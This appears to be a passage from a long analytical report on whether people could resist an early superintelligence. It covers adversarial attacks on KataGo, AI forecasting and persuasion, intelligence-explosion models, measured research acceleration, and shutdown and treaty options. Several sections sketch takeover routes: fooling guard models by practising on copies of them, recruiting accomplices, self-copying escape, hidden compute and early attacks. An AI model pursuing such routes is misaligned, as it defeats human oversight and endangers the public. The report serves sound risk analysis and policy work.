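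|---|---|
| Adding examples of known attacks to KataGo's training | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker trained against each other | 42% |
| Building a program with a different type of neural network | 78% |

All three attackers used variations on the ring, which people find easy to recognise and avoid. The repairs did help, since new attackers needed more computing power and won less often than the original had. Training KataGo to beat any one known attacker took little computing power, but this didn't teach it to defend against the ring in general.

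The studies show that a system far better than people on average can still be vulnerable to them. But the researchers had advantages that people might lack in a struggle with an AI. They had a copy of their opponent, they could lose as many games as they liked, and the copy did not learn from its defeats. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before an automated search found them. People would have the best chance of finding such a weakness while the developers still controlled the AI.

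The same method could work against people. An AI might practise on copies of the older models that guard a company's computers until it found a trick that fooled them every time. Doing this to a government would be harder, because nobody can copy a government and its members talk to one another after a defeat.

### How far a board game resembles the world

Narayanan and Kapoor think games like chess and Go give a misleading picture of what superintelligence could do. These games have fixed rules, the players take turns, and both see the whole board. In their view, machines dominate chess because it rewards rapid calculation, and few real tasks do. Where a real task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they argue that people can build a narrow tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. This is a fair point about most work, but it is less reassuring about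 a conflict in which one side can decide how fast the other must respond.

The other differences from chess don't all favour the same side. Hidden information adds luck, which gives weaker players more chances, but it also lets a system prepare without being seen. Unlike a chess player, an AI might win over people or other models on the opposing side, but its opponents might be able to switch it off.

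The most important difference from a real-world contest may be that, in chess, a player's pieces hardly ever increase in number. An AI that started with few resources in the real world could earn, borrow or steal more before anyone knew a contest had begun. The small handicaps that Leela can overcome are therefore a poor guide to how few resources an AI could start with, but a better guide to how many it would need by the time it acted openly. People could use the same period to strengthen their defences, and ratings don't predict which side would gain more.

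### Forecasting

Predicting what opponents will do next is valuable in any contest, but nobody can do it perfectly. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly people working in teams with simple automated tools. They argued that chance plays such a large part in these events that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be.

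The Brier score, which most forecasting tests use, shows how this could happen. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and on average scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Someone who says 80 percent averages 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8², or 0.22. Chance accounts for the 0.21, and no amount of intelligence can remove it. Missing the true probability by ten percentage points adds only 0.01.

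ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 points ahead, about a year's worth of AI progress. A perfect forecaster would lose that much if every forecast were off by 13 percentage points.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap in accuracy between the best AI system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters had become too small to distinguish from chance. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would appear 41 percent of the time. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute described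 the results as more consistent with equality than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even this. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are substantial. The human forecasts date from July 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how the same people would do on later questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better than individuals. The AI systems may also have relied on other people's judgement, since an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

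Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether forecasters on ForecastBench could improve on the market prices they had seen. By August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably done so, once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI's system and the typical superforecaster came closest. This weakens the claim that AI has developed superb judgement, but it also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there is little room to improve on the best human forecasts.

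Teams of people have done better in forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tests by the platform Metaculus, reports four quarterly contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems. The professionals won all four, although one win could have been luck, and their lead was larger in the spring of 2025 than in the summer of 2024. Those contests took place before the AI systems of 2026 existed. In a more recent tournament, an AI system came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Extending the trend in a straight line, the review projects that simple AI systems would pass the professionals around June 2027.

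So far, the evidence fits the prediction. AI has roughly caught up with superforecasters who worked alone in 2024, and nobody has shown that it can beat a good team working today. The harder test will come when AI matches the best people. If chance sets the limit, AI's scores should level off soon afterward, which didn't happen in chess. Human forecasters may also improve with AI's help. In an experiment with 991 people that the Metaculus review cites, an AI assistant made people's forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate.

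A hostile system might succeed with forecasts only as good as people's, because it could make them about thousands of opponents at once and choose plans that would work whoever won the next election.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. The condition that people act against their own interest is important because most experiments ask for much less. In one study they discuss, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without an AI persuading them. The paper acknowledges that its tests were not realistic social experiments.

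Success in such a test shows that a model can change opinions or encourage small sacrifices, but not that it could talk a guard into opening a laboratory or an officer into disobeying orders. No ethical experiment could come very close to testing that. The prediction about persuasion is therefore much less secure than the one about forecasting, where tournaments can at least measure skill.

Even if the prediction is right, it may protect people less than it seems to. An AI could pay someone generously for an errand that looked harmless, and that person would see no conflict with their own interests. It could also search for the few people who already wanted to help. If one person in 10,000 would agree, a system that approached a million people would find about 100 accomplices without being unusually persuasive. But the other 999,900 would be possible witnesses, so this would work only if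 the early requests aroused no suspicion.

### Finding flaws in software

AI could get much further ahead in software security, because attacks are quick to test and chance plays little part. Williams noted that AI systems found thousands of vulnerabilities this year. Human experts had either missed them or never looked for them.

This is strong evidence that AI can search more code than experts can, but weaker evidence that it understands code more deeply, because it doesn't compare AI with experts who had the same programs and the same amount of time. The difference may hardly matter to an attacker, who can exploit a flaw however it was found.

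A very small edge can be enough here. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and the defenders' AI finds 95, which the defenders repair. An attacker's AI that finds the same 95 and two more is barely better, but it has two ways in. An AI that finds only 60 flaws could be just as dangerous if two of them were among the five the defenders missed. As with KataGo, the attacker only needs to find something the defender can't, and may manage this even if it is weaker overall.

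Defenders also have an advantage, because they can search their programs for flaws before releasing them. Their repairs use up some of what Christiano called "free energy", but only if people install the repairs and if new code, much of it written by AI, doesn't add flaws faster than the old ones disappear.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the benefit from one more unit of something its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being cleverer helps with a particular task, and how soon. He listed five things that can hold a very intelligent system back.

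| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. |
| Missing data | Physicists have many theories about particles but too few measurements to choose between them. |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead. |
| Constraints from people | Laws, habits and government decisions slow down new technology. |
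| Physical laws | Nothing can travel faster than light. |

Amodei was writing about the benefits of AI that behaves well, and his fourth limit depends on that good behavior. A hostile system would not wait for permission to run a clinical trial. People could still hinder it, but only if they noticed what it was doing and acted against it.

He also argued that most of these limits weaken with time. A clever system might learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, or build an instrument to collect the missing data. He expects intelligence to help a great deal in biology because a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the field's progress. The same small group of researchers often makes several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial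 immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, draws a less dramatic conclusion from Amodei's idea. He observes that Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80 percent went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. He thinks intelligence is most valuable where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, coding and financial markets. People use it in those fields first, which leaves problems where it helps less, so he doubts that its power will keep growing.

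The Manhattan Project figures show that brilliant physicists could not have built a bomb without factories. They don't show that the physicists contributed only 4 percent of the result, since the factories would have been useless without a design. Mukunda also describes how the Wright brothers beat Samuel Langley to powered flight, although Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful. The brothers tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and learned from the results. Mukunda tells the story to show the value of feedback, but it is also a case of people with a better method defeating an opponent with far more resources.

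### Who chooses the contest

A system that wanted power could avoid the fields where intelligence helps little, just as a jagged system could choose plans that avoid its weak skills. Suppose it has a lead of 800 points in one field, 100 in another and none in a third, and that a single contest decides everything. If the field is picked at random, the system's expected score is 0.71, the average of 0.99, 0.64 and 0.50. The expected score rises to 0.99 if the system picks the field and falls to 0.50 if people do. Studies of the average return to intelligence would miss most of the difference made by who picks the field.

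The attacker often decides when and where to begin. But people can limit its options in advance by deciding, for instance, which networks an AI can reach and which orders need a signature on paper. Leela's human opponents did something similar when they exchanged pieces and steered the game towards positions where an extra rook mattered more than calculation.

Real conflicts also seldom end with one contest. A system that was superb at hacking might empty a bank's accounts within minutes, but it would have to spend the money before the bank reversed the transfers. To build factories with it, the system would need builders, suppliers and years of undisturbed work. Each step would take the system further from hacking and give people another chance to respond.

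## How long a modest or uneven stage would last

People can act against an early superintelligence only while they can still beat it, and governments are slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the United States drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Ten years would leave time for many decisions of that kind, but a month might not be enough for one.

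How long this stage would last depends partly on how much AI would have to improve before people could no longer cope with it, which nobody knows how to measure. It also depends on how fast AI improves. Economists have a model of that pace, and this autumn outside researchers published the first detailed measurements from inside a leading AI company.

### When AI does the research

Most analyses of an intelligence explosion start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version for AI, A is the quality of the software, such as how much work it gets out of a given computer, and E is the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of A is then:

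growth rate of A = c × E^L ÷ A^B

Here c is a constant, and L measures how much extra effort helps. If L is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect L to be below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. B measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, effort grows with the software, since a company whose software is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same computers. E is then proportional to A, and the formula becomes:

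growth rate of A = constant × A^(L − B)

Researchers usually compare L and B using the ratio r = L/B. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and if it is below 1, progress slows down but doesn't stop.

Suppose B is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes time T. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(L − B), so each doubling takes 2^(B − L) times as long as the one before.

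| | L = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | L = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | T | T |
| Second doubling | 0.93T | 1.07T |
| Tenth doubling | 0.54T | 1.87T |
| First three doublings together | 2.8T | 3.2T |
| All ten doublings together | 7.5T | 14T |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. They take only about twice as long when r is 0.8 as when it is 1.2, even though progress slows in the first case and accelerates in the second. If three doublings were enough to make a system too capable for humans to oppose, r would hardly matter, and the length of the stage would depend almost entirely on T.

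T could change abruptly when AI takes over the research, because effort would jump. The next table starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the computation needed to train a given model. A tenfold jump in effort multiplies the pace by 10^L, which is about 4 when L is 0.6 and 2.5 when L is 0.4.

| Time for ten doublings | L = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | L = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
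|---|---|---|
| Effort does not jump | 34 months | 63 months |
| Effort jumps tenfold | 8 months | 25 months |

Even the version that gradually slows down finishes sooner with a jump than the accelerating version does without one. Anyone who hopes for a long modest stage therefore needs a reason to think that the first few doublings would be slow, as well as an argument that r is below 1.

### Estimates of r

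*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most prominent recent estimates of r. The paper is by 22 researchers, including Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who had analysed the same feedback loop in 2025. It relies on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three fields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only one excludes values below 1.

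Averaged over the three fields, L is 1.40 and B is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. This calculation leaves out shortages of computers and data, and any sudden jump in research effort. Chan and colleagues, however, estimate that one company's computers could run the equivalent of at least a few million top researchers, while leading companies employ thousands.

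An L of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make the gain less than twofold. A likely reason is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias r upwards. If L were 1 and B stayed the same, r would be 0.99, and progress would continue at an almost constant rate instead of exploding.

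Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also assume that a more capable system is worth only a proportionally larger number of researchers, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, which could make their estimate too high or too low.

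*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that in traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, ideas get harder to find so quickly that steady growth needs ever more researchers. Historical studies find the same for software and AI algorithms when the supply of research labour is fixed. This is consistent with an r above 1, because r describes what happens when better software supplies the additional researchers. But it means that the explosion depends on AI replacing people almost completely, since otherwise the slow growth of the human workforce limits progress.

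### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth could keep accelerating until AI was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs far better evidence than its defenders have offered. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, and that computers will run into physical limits. He also notes that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance. In chess, for example, ratings rose roughly in a straight line while hardware improved exponentially. Genewein and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, cite Thorstad and agree that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption.

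The chess example depends on the scale used to measure strength, as Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither description is more correct, and nobody has agreed on a scale for intelligence in general. Thorstad is right that exponential growth in inputs need not produce exponential growth in intelligence, but the chess record doesn't show that the gains were small.

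Thorstad's other objections are good reasons to doubt that acceleration could go on for very long, but they are less useful for estimating how long people could still beat an early superintelligence. That stage might end after a few doublings, long before physical limits mattered, and growth doesn't have to accelerate to get that far. The modest stage could therefore be short even if Thorstad is right about the singularity.

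### Steps that take time

Ord adds that improvement also has a limit he calls the generation time, which is how long one AI system takes to build the next. The usual formula leaves this out because it treats improvement as continuous, but in practice the next system can't start work until it is finished.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined machines that take two years to double the speed of computers. If the machines do the design work, the faster ones need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would take only four years. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each generation takes falls quickly towards zero. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, this can't happen, however much each generation improves on the last.

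A modest or uneven stage seems very likely to last some minimum time, because training a leading model can take three months or more, and designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

A long generation time protects people less than it may seem to. Suppose research makes the software twice as good every month and a new model takes three months to train. Each model would then be about eight times as good as the last by this measure. People might watch a slightly superhuman system for three months and then face one far beyond it. They might also go directly from a system they could easily control to one they couldn't, with no modest stage. Ord warns that bigger jumps between releases would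 remove society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI. Bigger jumps would also leave rivals further behind, which weakens Christiano's argument that the world would already have AI nearly as good as the newest system.

Developers can also improve a model without training a new one. For example, a different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on unfamiliar puzzle games. Chan and colleagues say such improvements might avoid the need for long training runs, but that nobody knows how much improvement is possible this way.

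### Experiments and computing power

Genewein and colleagues observe that even researchers who think at superhuman speed have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. This is clearly true of chips and robots, which have to be manufactured. It applies less to software, where an experiment usually means training a model and measuring its performance.

The counterargument is that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose better hypotheses. Some evidence for this comes from studies, cited by Chan and colleagues, in which AI systems were better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work, at least in some situations. A system with excellent research judgement might avoid most of the failed experiments that take up human researchers' time.

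Computing power is a more serious limit, because a company can copy its artificial researchers far more quickly than it can build data centres. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more or better researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power. In their baseline analysis, they found that this was possible. But if useful experiments have to be about as large as the biggest training runs, a huge surplus of either research labour or computing power is worth little without the other. On that assumption, Chan and colleagues say, the available data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

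It is still unclear which assumption is closer to the truth. Small experiments sometimes mislead, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. But researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and automated researchers might find better ways to do so. Of all the limits on software progress, the need for large experiments is probably the most likely to stretch the modest stage from months to years. But it would do so only while the supply of computers grew slowly, and companies are buying them as fast as they can.

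Some research may also stay hard to automate. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If a tenth of the work still needed people at their usual speed, Amdahl's law would limit the acceleration to tenfold. A tenfold acceleration would still shorten a ten-year stage to one year.

### Judging work better than one's own

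Training requires a way to tell better answers from worse ones. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of such a method for superhuman systems the "Evaluation Problem", and consider it among the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Developers would need tests that measure general ability, work on superhuman systems, give quick and detailed results, and show whether a system is safe. Otherwise, a system that modified itself might get worse without anyone noticing, or get better only at passing tests.

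AI can help write tests and speed up human judges, and it can produce work that a computer can check, such as proofs. Genewein and colleagues think this deals with the quantity of evaluation but not with its generality or with safety, which they consider open problems.

This problem may affect AI research less than most fields. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can change a training method, observe the result quickly and keep whatever speeds up their own progress. In biology the feedback is slower, noisier or more expensive. The Evaluation Problem could therefore lengthen the uneven stage without lengthening the modest one. A system might go from slightly to vastly superhuman at coding and mathematics within months, while its diplomacy or long-range planning improved slowly.

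Ord argues that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at work that has no clear way to be scored. An explosion in efficiency could then end with a system that was still worse than people at some things. This is the best theoretical argument for a lasting uneven stage, and it supports Toner's view that gaps persist where answers are hard to check. But people facing such a system would have to defeat it through its remaining weaknesses, because they could not come close to matching its strengths.

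Lerchner hypothesizes that models trained on human writing can't form new concepts from raw data, a limit called the abstraction barrier. Scientists form new concepts constantly, so an AI that couldn't might stay near the human level however large its developers made it. The limit would be hard to detect from a model's successes, because a model with it could still settle a famous conjecture by combining known ideas in a new way.

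If the barrier exists, the modest stage could last until researchers found a new way to train AI. Genewein and colleagues suggest that systems could learn concepts by acting in the world, or in simulations, instead of from human descriptions. AlphaZero did something similar in games, becoming superhuman by playing against itself. But its programmers gave it the rules and a clear definition of winning, which a system learning from the real world would not have. If enough fast copies could together amount to superintelligence anyway, the barrier would limit how deeply AI thinks but do little to limit how dangerous it is.

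### What laboratories measured in 2026

AI now does a large share of the work at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this trend could lead to systems that design their own successors. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

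In October, Google DeepMind said that it had seen no significant acceleration in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company's index of AI capabilities had kept rising at the same rate, and that people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to more computing power and investment. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. The two statements may be compatible if progress sped up late in the year, but an interview is much weaker evidence than an index.

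The most detailed study comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures.

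| Data and method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to public tests than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

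METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR also says that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. The published numbers come mainly from tasks with clear answers, where AI improves fastest, so they are good evidence that progress has sped up in such fields but weak evidence about judgement or strategy.

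### From twice as fast to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, reasons backwards from its result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She thinks doubled progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work.

1. AI capabilities depend on both software and training compute. If only the software speeds up, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
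2. Software progress depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to work 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as fast.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

The result is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, but such reports deserve little weight. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people struggle to estimate these effects accurately.

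Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her second step, researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple the pace of software progress, which would make L only 0.5. With the value of 1.01 for B that Chan and colleagues use, r would be about 0.5, and the loop would weaken unless companies kept adding computers. Combining the two sets of estimates this way is crude, but it shows that a large speed-up today is not in itself evidence that r is above 1. Effort is rising because AI is taking over more of the work, and that source of growth ends once AI does all of it.

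Others find the extrapolation more convincing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says it puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's internal figures and projected that its AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In mid-November, Croxton's (2026) defence-press article *'I was seriously wrong'* reported that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as the following year.

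Williams defends what he calls a responsible form of scepticism. He accepts that AI is improving rapidly, but thinks that predictions of the largest and fastest transformation in history should start with a low probability. He expects self-improvement to be slower than its believers think, and superintelligence to be more uneven and less powerful, so he is in effect forecasting a long modest or uneven stage. Williams concedes that none of the arguments for this view is decisive, and that sceptics have a poor record on AI's abilities. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

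Forecasts of AI's effect on research have also been too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. These misses are a reason to take forecasts of a short stage seriously, but nobody has yet observed how the loop behaves once AI does all the research. The speedup METR measured would halve any stage that depends on well-specified tasks, so four years of progress at the old pace would take two. A stage of only a few months would require much more acceleration, or a system that needed very little improvement to move past the modest or uneven stage.

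People outside the companies may not know when the stage has begun. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. In August, Anthropic wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

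Anthropic has also set an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. If progress were twice as fast as before, developers would have made about 32 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace in those sixteen weeks.

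## Whether people could stop such a system, and where a ban should draw its line

A ban on superintelligence could wait until a superintelligent system existed if people could reliably stop that system. Otherwise, the ban would have to take effect before anyone trained one. Where to draw the line therefore depends partly on how much control people would have over a new system and how quickly they could lose that control.

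### What people would control

At first, people would control everything the system ran on. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries closely tied to one of the two. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. The post describes *Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The group estimates that the American and Chinese governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

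The ways people could control such a system work at very different speeds. Cutting the power to a data centre stops everything in it at once. Closing a chip factory limits how many computers a system can gain later, but doesn't affect the chips already installed. Laws can stop companies from renting computers to an AI, but only if the companies obey. Police or soldiers could seize a data centre whose owners refused to close it, if they knew which one to seize.

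The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would strengthen this control in advance. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to declared sites that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Training runs would need approval starting at 10²² arithmetic operations, which 16 H100s could do in about a week. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the proposed limit, would take them about two years.

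Hidden chips would matter more if somebody had already trained the system. OpenAI's fleet could have run 4 million copies of Karnofsky's hypothetical AI. If governments missed 1.5 percent of a fleet that size, the computers they missed could still run 60,000 copies.

### What could weaken that control

Stopping a rogue AI that had copied itself widely might mean shutting down large parts of the internet, according to the news site Vox, which reports that leading models already run in several data centres. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, studied emergency measures of this kind and found that their chances of success were mixed and that they would cause a great deal of collateral damage.

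A first escape is easier to prevent than to reverse. Under Plan A, data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model out over the network would take decades, but this would not help if the model had already escaped.

Switching AI off also becomes more disruptive as the economy comes to depend on it, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If AI ran payments, deliveries and hospital schedules, a government would want very strong evidence before stopping it. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, describes a company that officially uses its AI only as an adviser. The advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by rejecting it, and in practice the AI runs the company even though it is still confined.

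Some people might help the system. Sotala lists reasons developers might deliberately release an AI: competition, crime, moral conviction, misplaced confidence in its safety, or desperation, such as when they are close to death. The same motives could lead people to hide computers from inspectors or fight a shutdown in court.

People might also notice such a system too late to stop it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players, acting as senior American security officials, had to interpret a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents and recommend a response. The players had a visible attack to discuss, but real officials would have much less evidence if a system copied itself quietly and then waited.

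An early system might not be able to wait, though. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which a model with harmful goals doesn't know how to build a more capable successor that would share them, just as its developers don't know how to make the model share theirs. Rather than risk building a successor with different goals, the model flees. Worried employees tell the public, so people are warned while the model is still roughly at the human level.

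To stop a system that has spread, people must notice in time, agree to act and then reach every copy that matters. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success when the earlier ones succeed, the overall chance is 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

Defences that don't depend on finding every copy would improve those odds. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND proposal to protect infrastructure well enough to withstand attacks by a superintelligence. This would also help against people who used an obedient AI to attack. According to the draft treaty's commentary, however, some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and AI may learn to attack computer systems before defenders have secured them all. This is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but an AI would still need to be more capable to do serious harm against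 stronger defences.

### Catastrophe without victory

People could defeat an AI and still suffer a disaster. In addition to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society but not necessarily enough to take control of the world. He defines a catastrophe as serious damage on a global scale, such as ten million or more deaths. An AI that killed that many people before it was defeated would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

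An AI may need only a few abilities to gain a major advantage. Sotala calls these "crucial capabilities" and discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI could be dangerous in one of these fields and poor at almost everything else. How good it would have to be depends on people's defences. Sometimes superhuman ability isn't needed, since a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

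A system that expects a rival to overtake it may attack early, even if it will probably fail. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of taking over now and would have a 40 percent chance after another year of preparation. If there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will act first and ruin its plan, waiting gives it only a 4 percent chance (0.1 × 0.4), so acting now serves its goals better. Sotala describes a world in which many weak systems reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Even a failed attack could weaken the institutions that would have to deal with the next one.

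A ban only on systems that could conquer the world would not cover some that could kill millions. The draft treaty's definition of superintelligence has this gap because it covers only AI able to destroy humanity, but the treaty's limits on training would apply well before AI became that capable.

### Three systems that people might face

How much people could do to stop a system, and how soon they would know they had to, depends on how capable it is in each field. Suppose again that the best human experts score 10 in each of five fields, this time mathematics, hacking, laboratory science, persuasion and planning. A modest system scores 12 in all five. A mathematical system scores 40 in mathematics and 8 in the other four, and a hacking system scores 40 in hacking and 8 in the other four.

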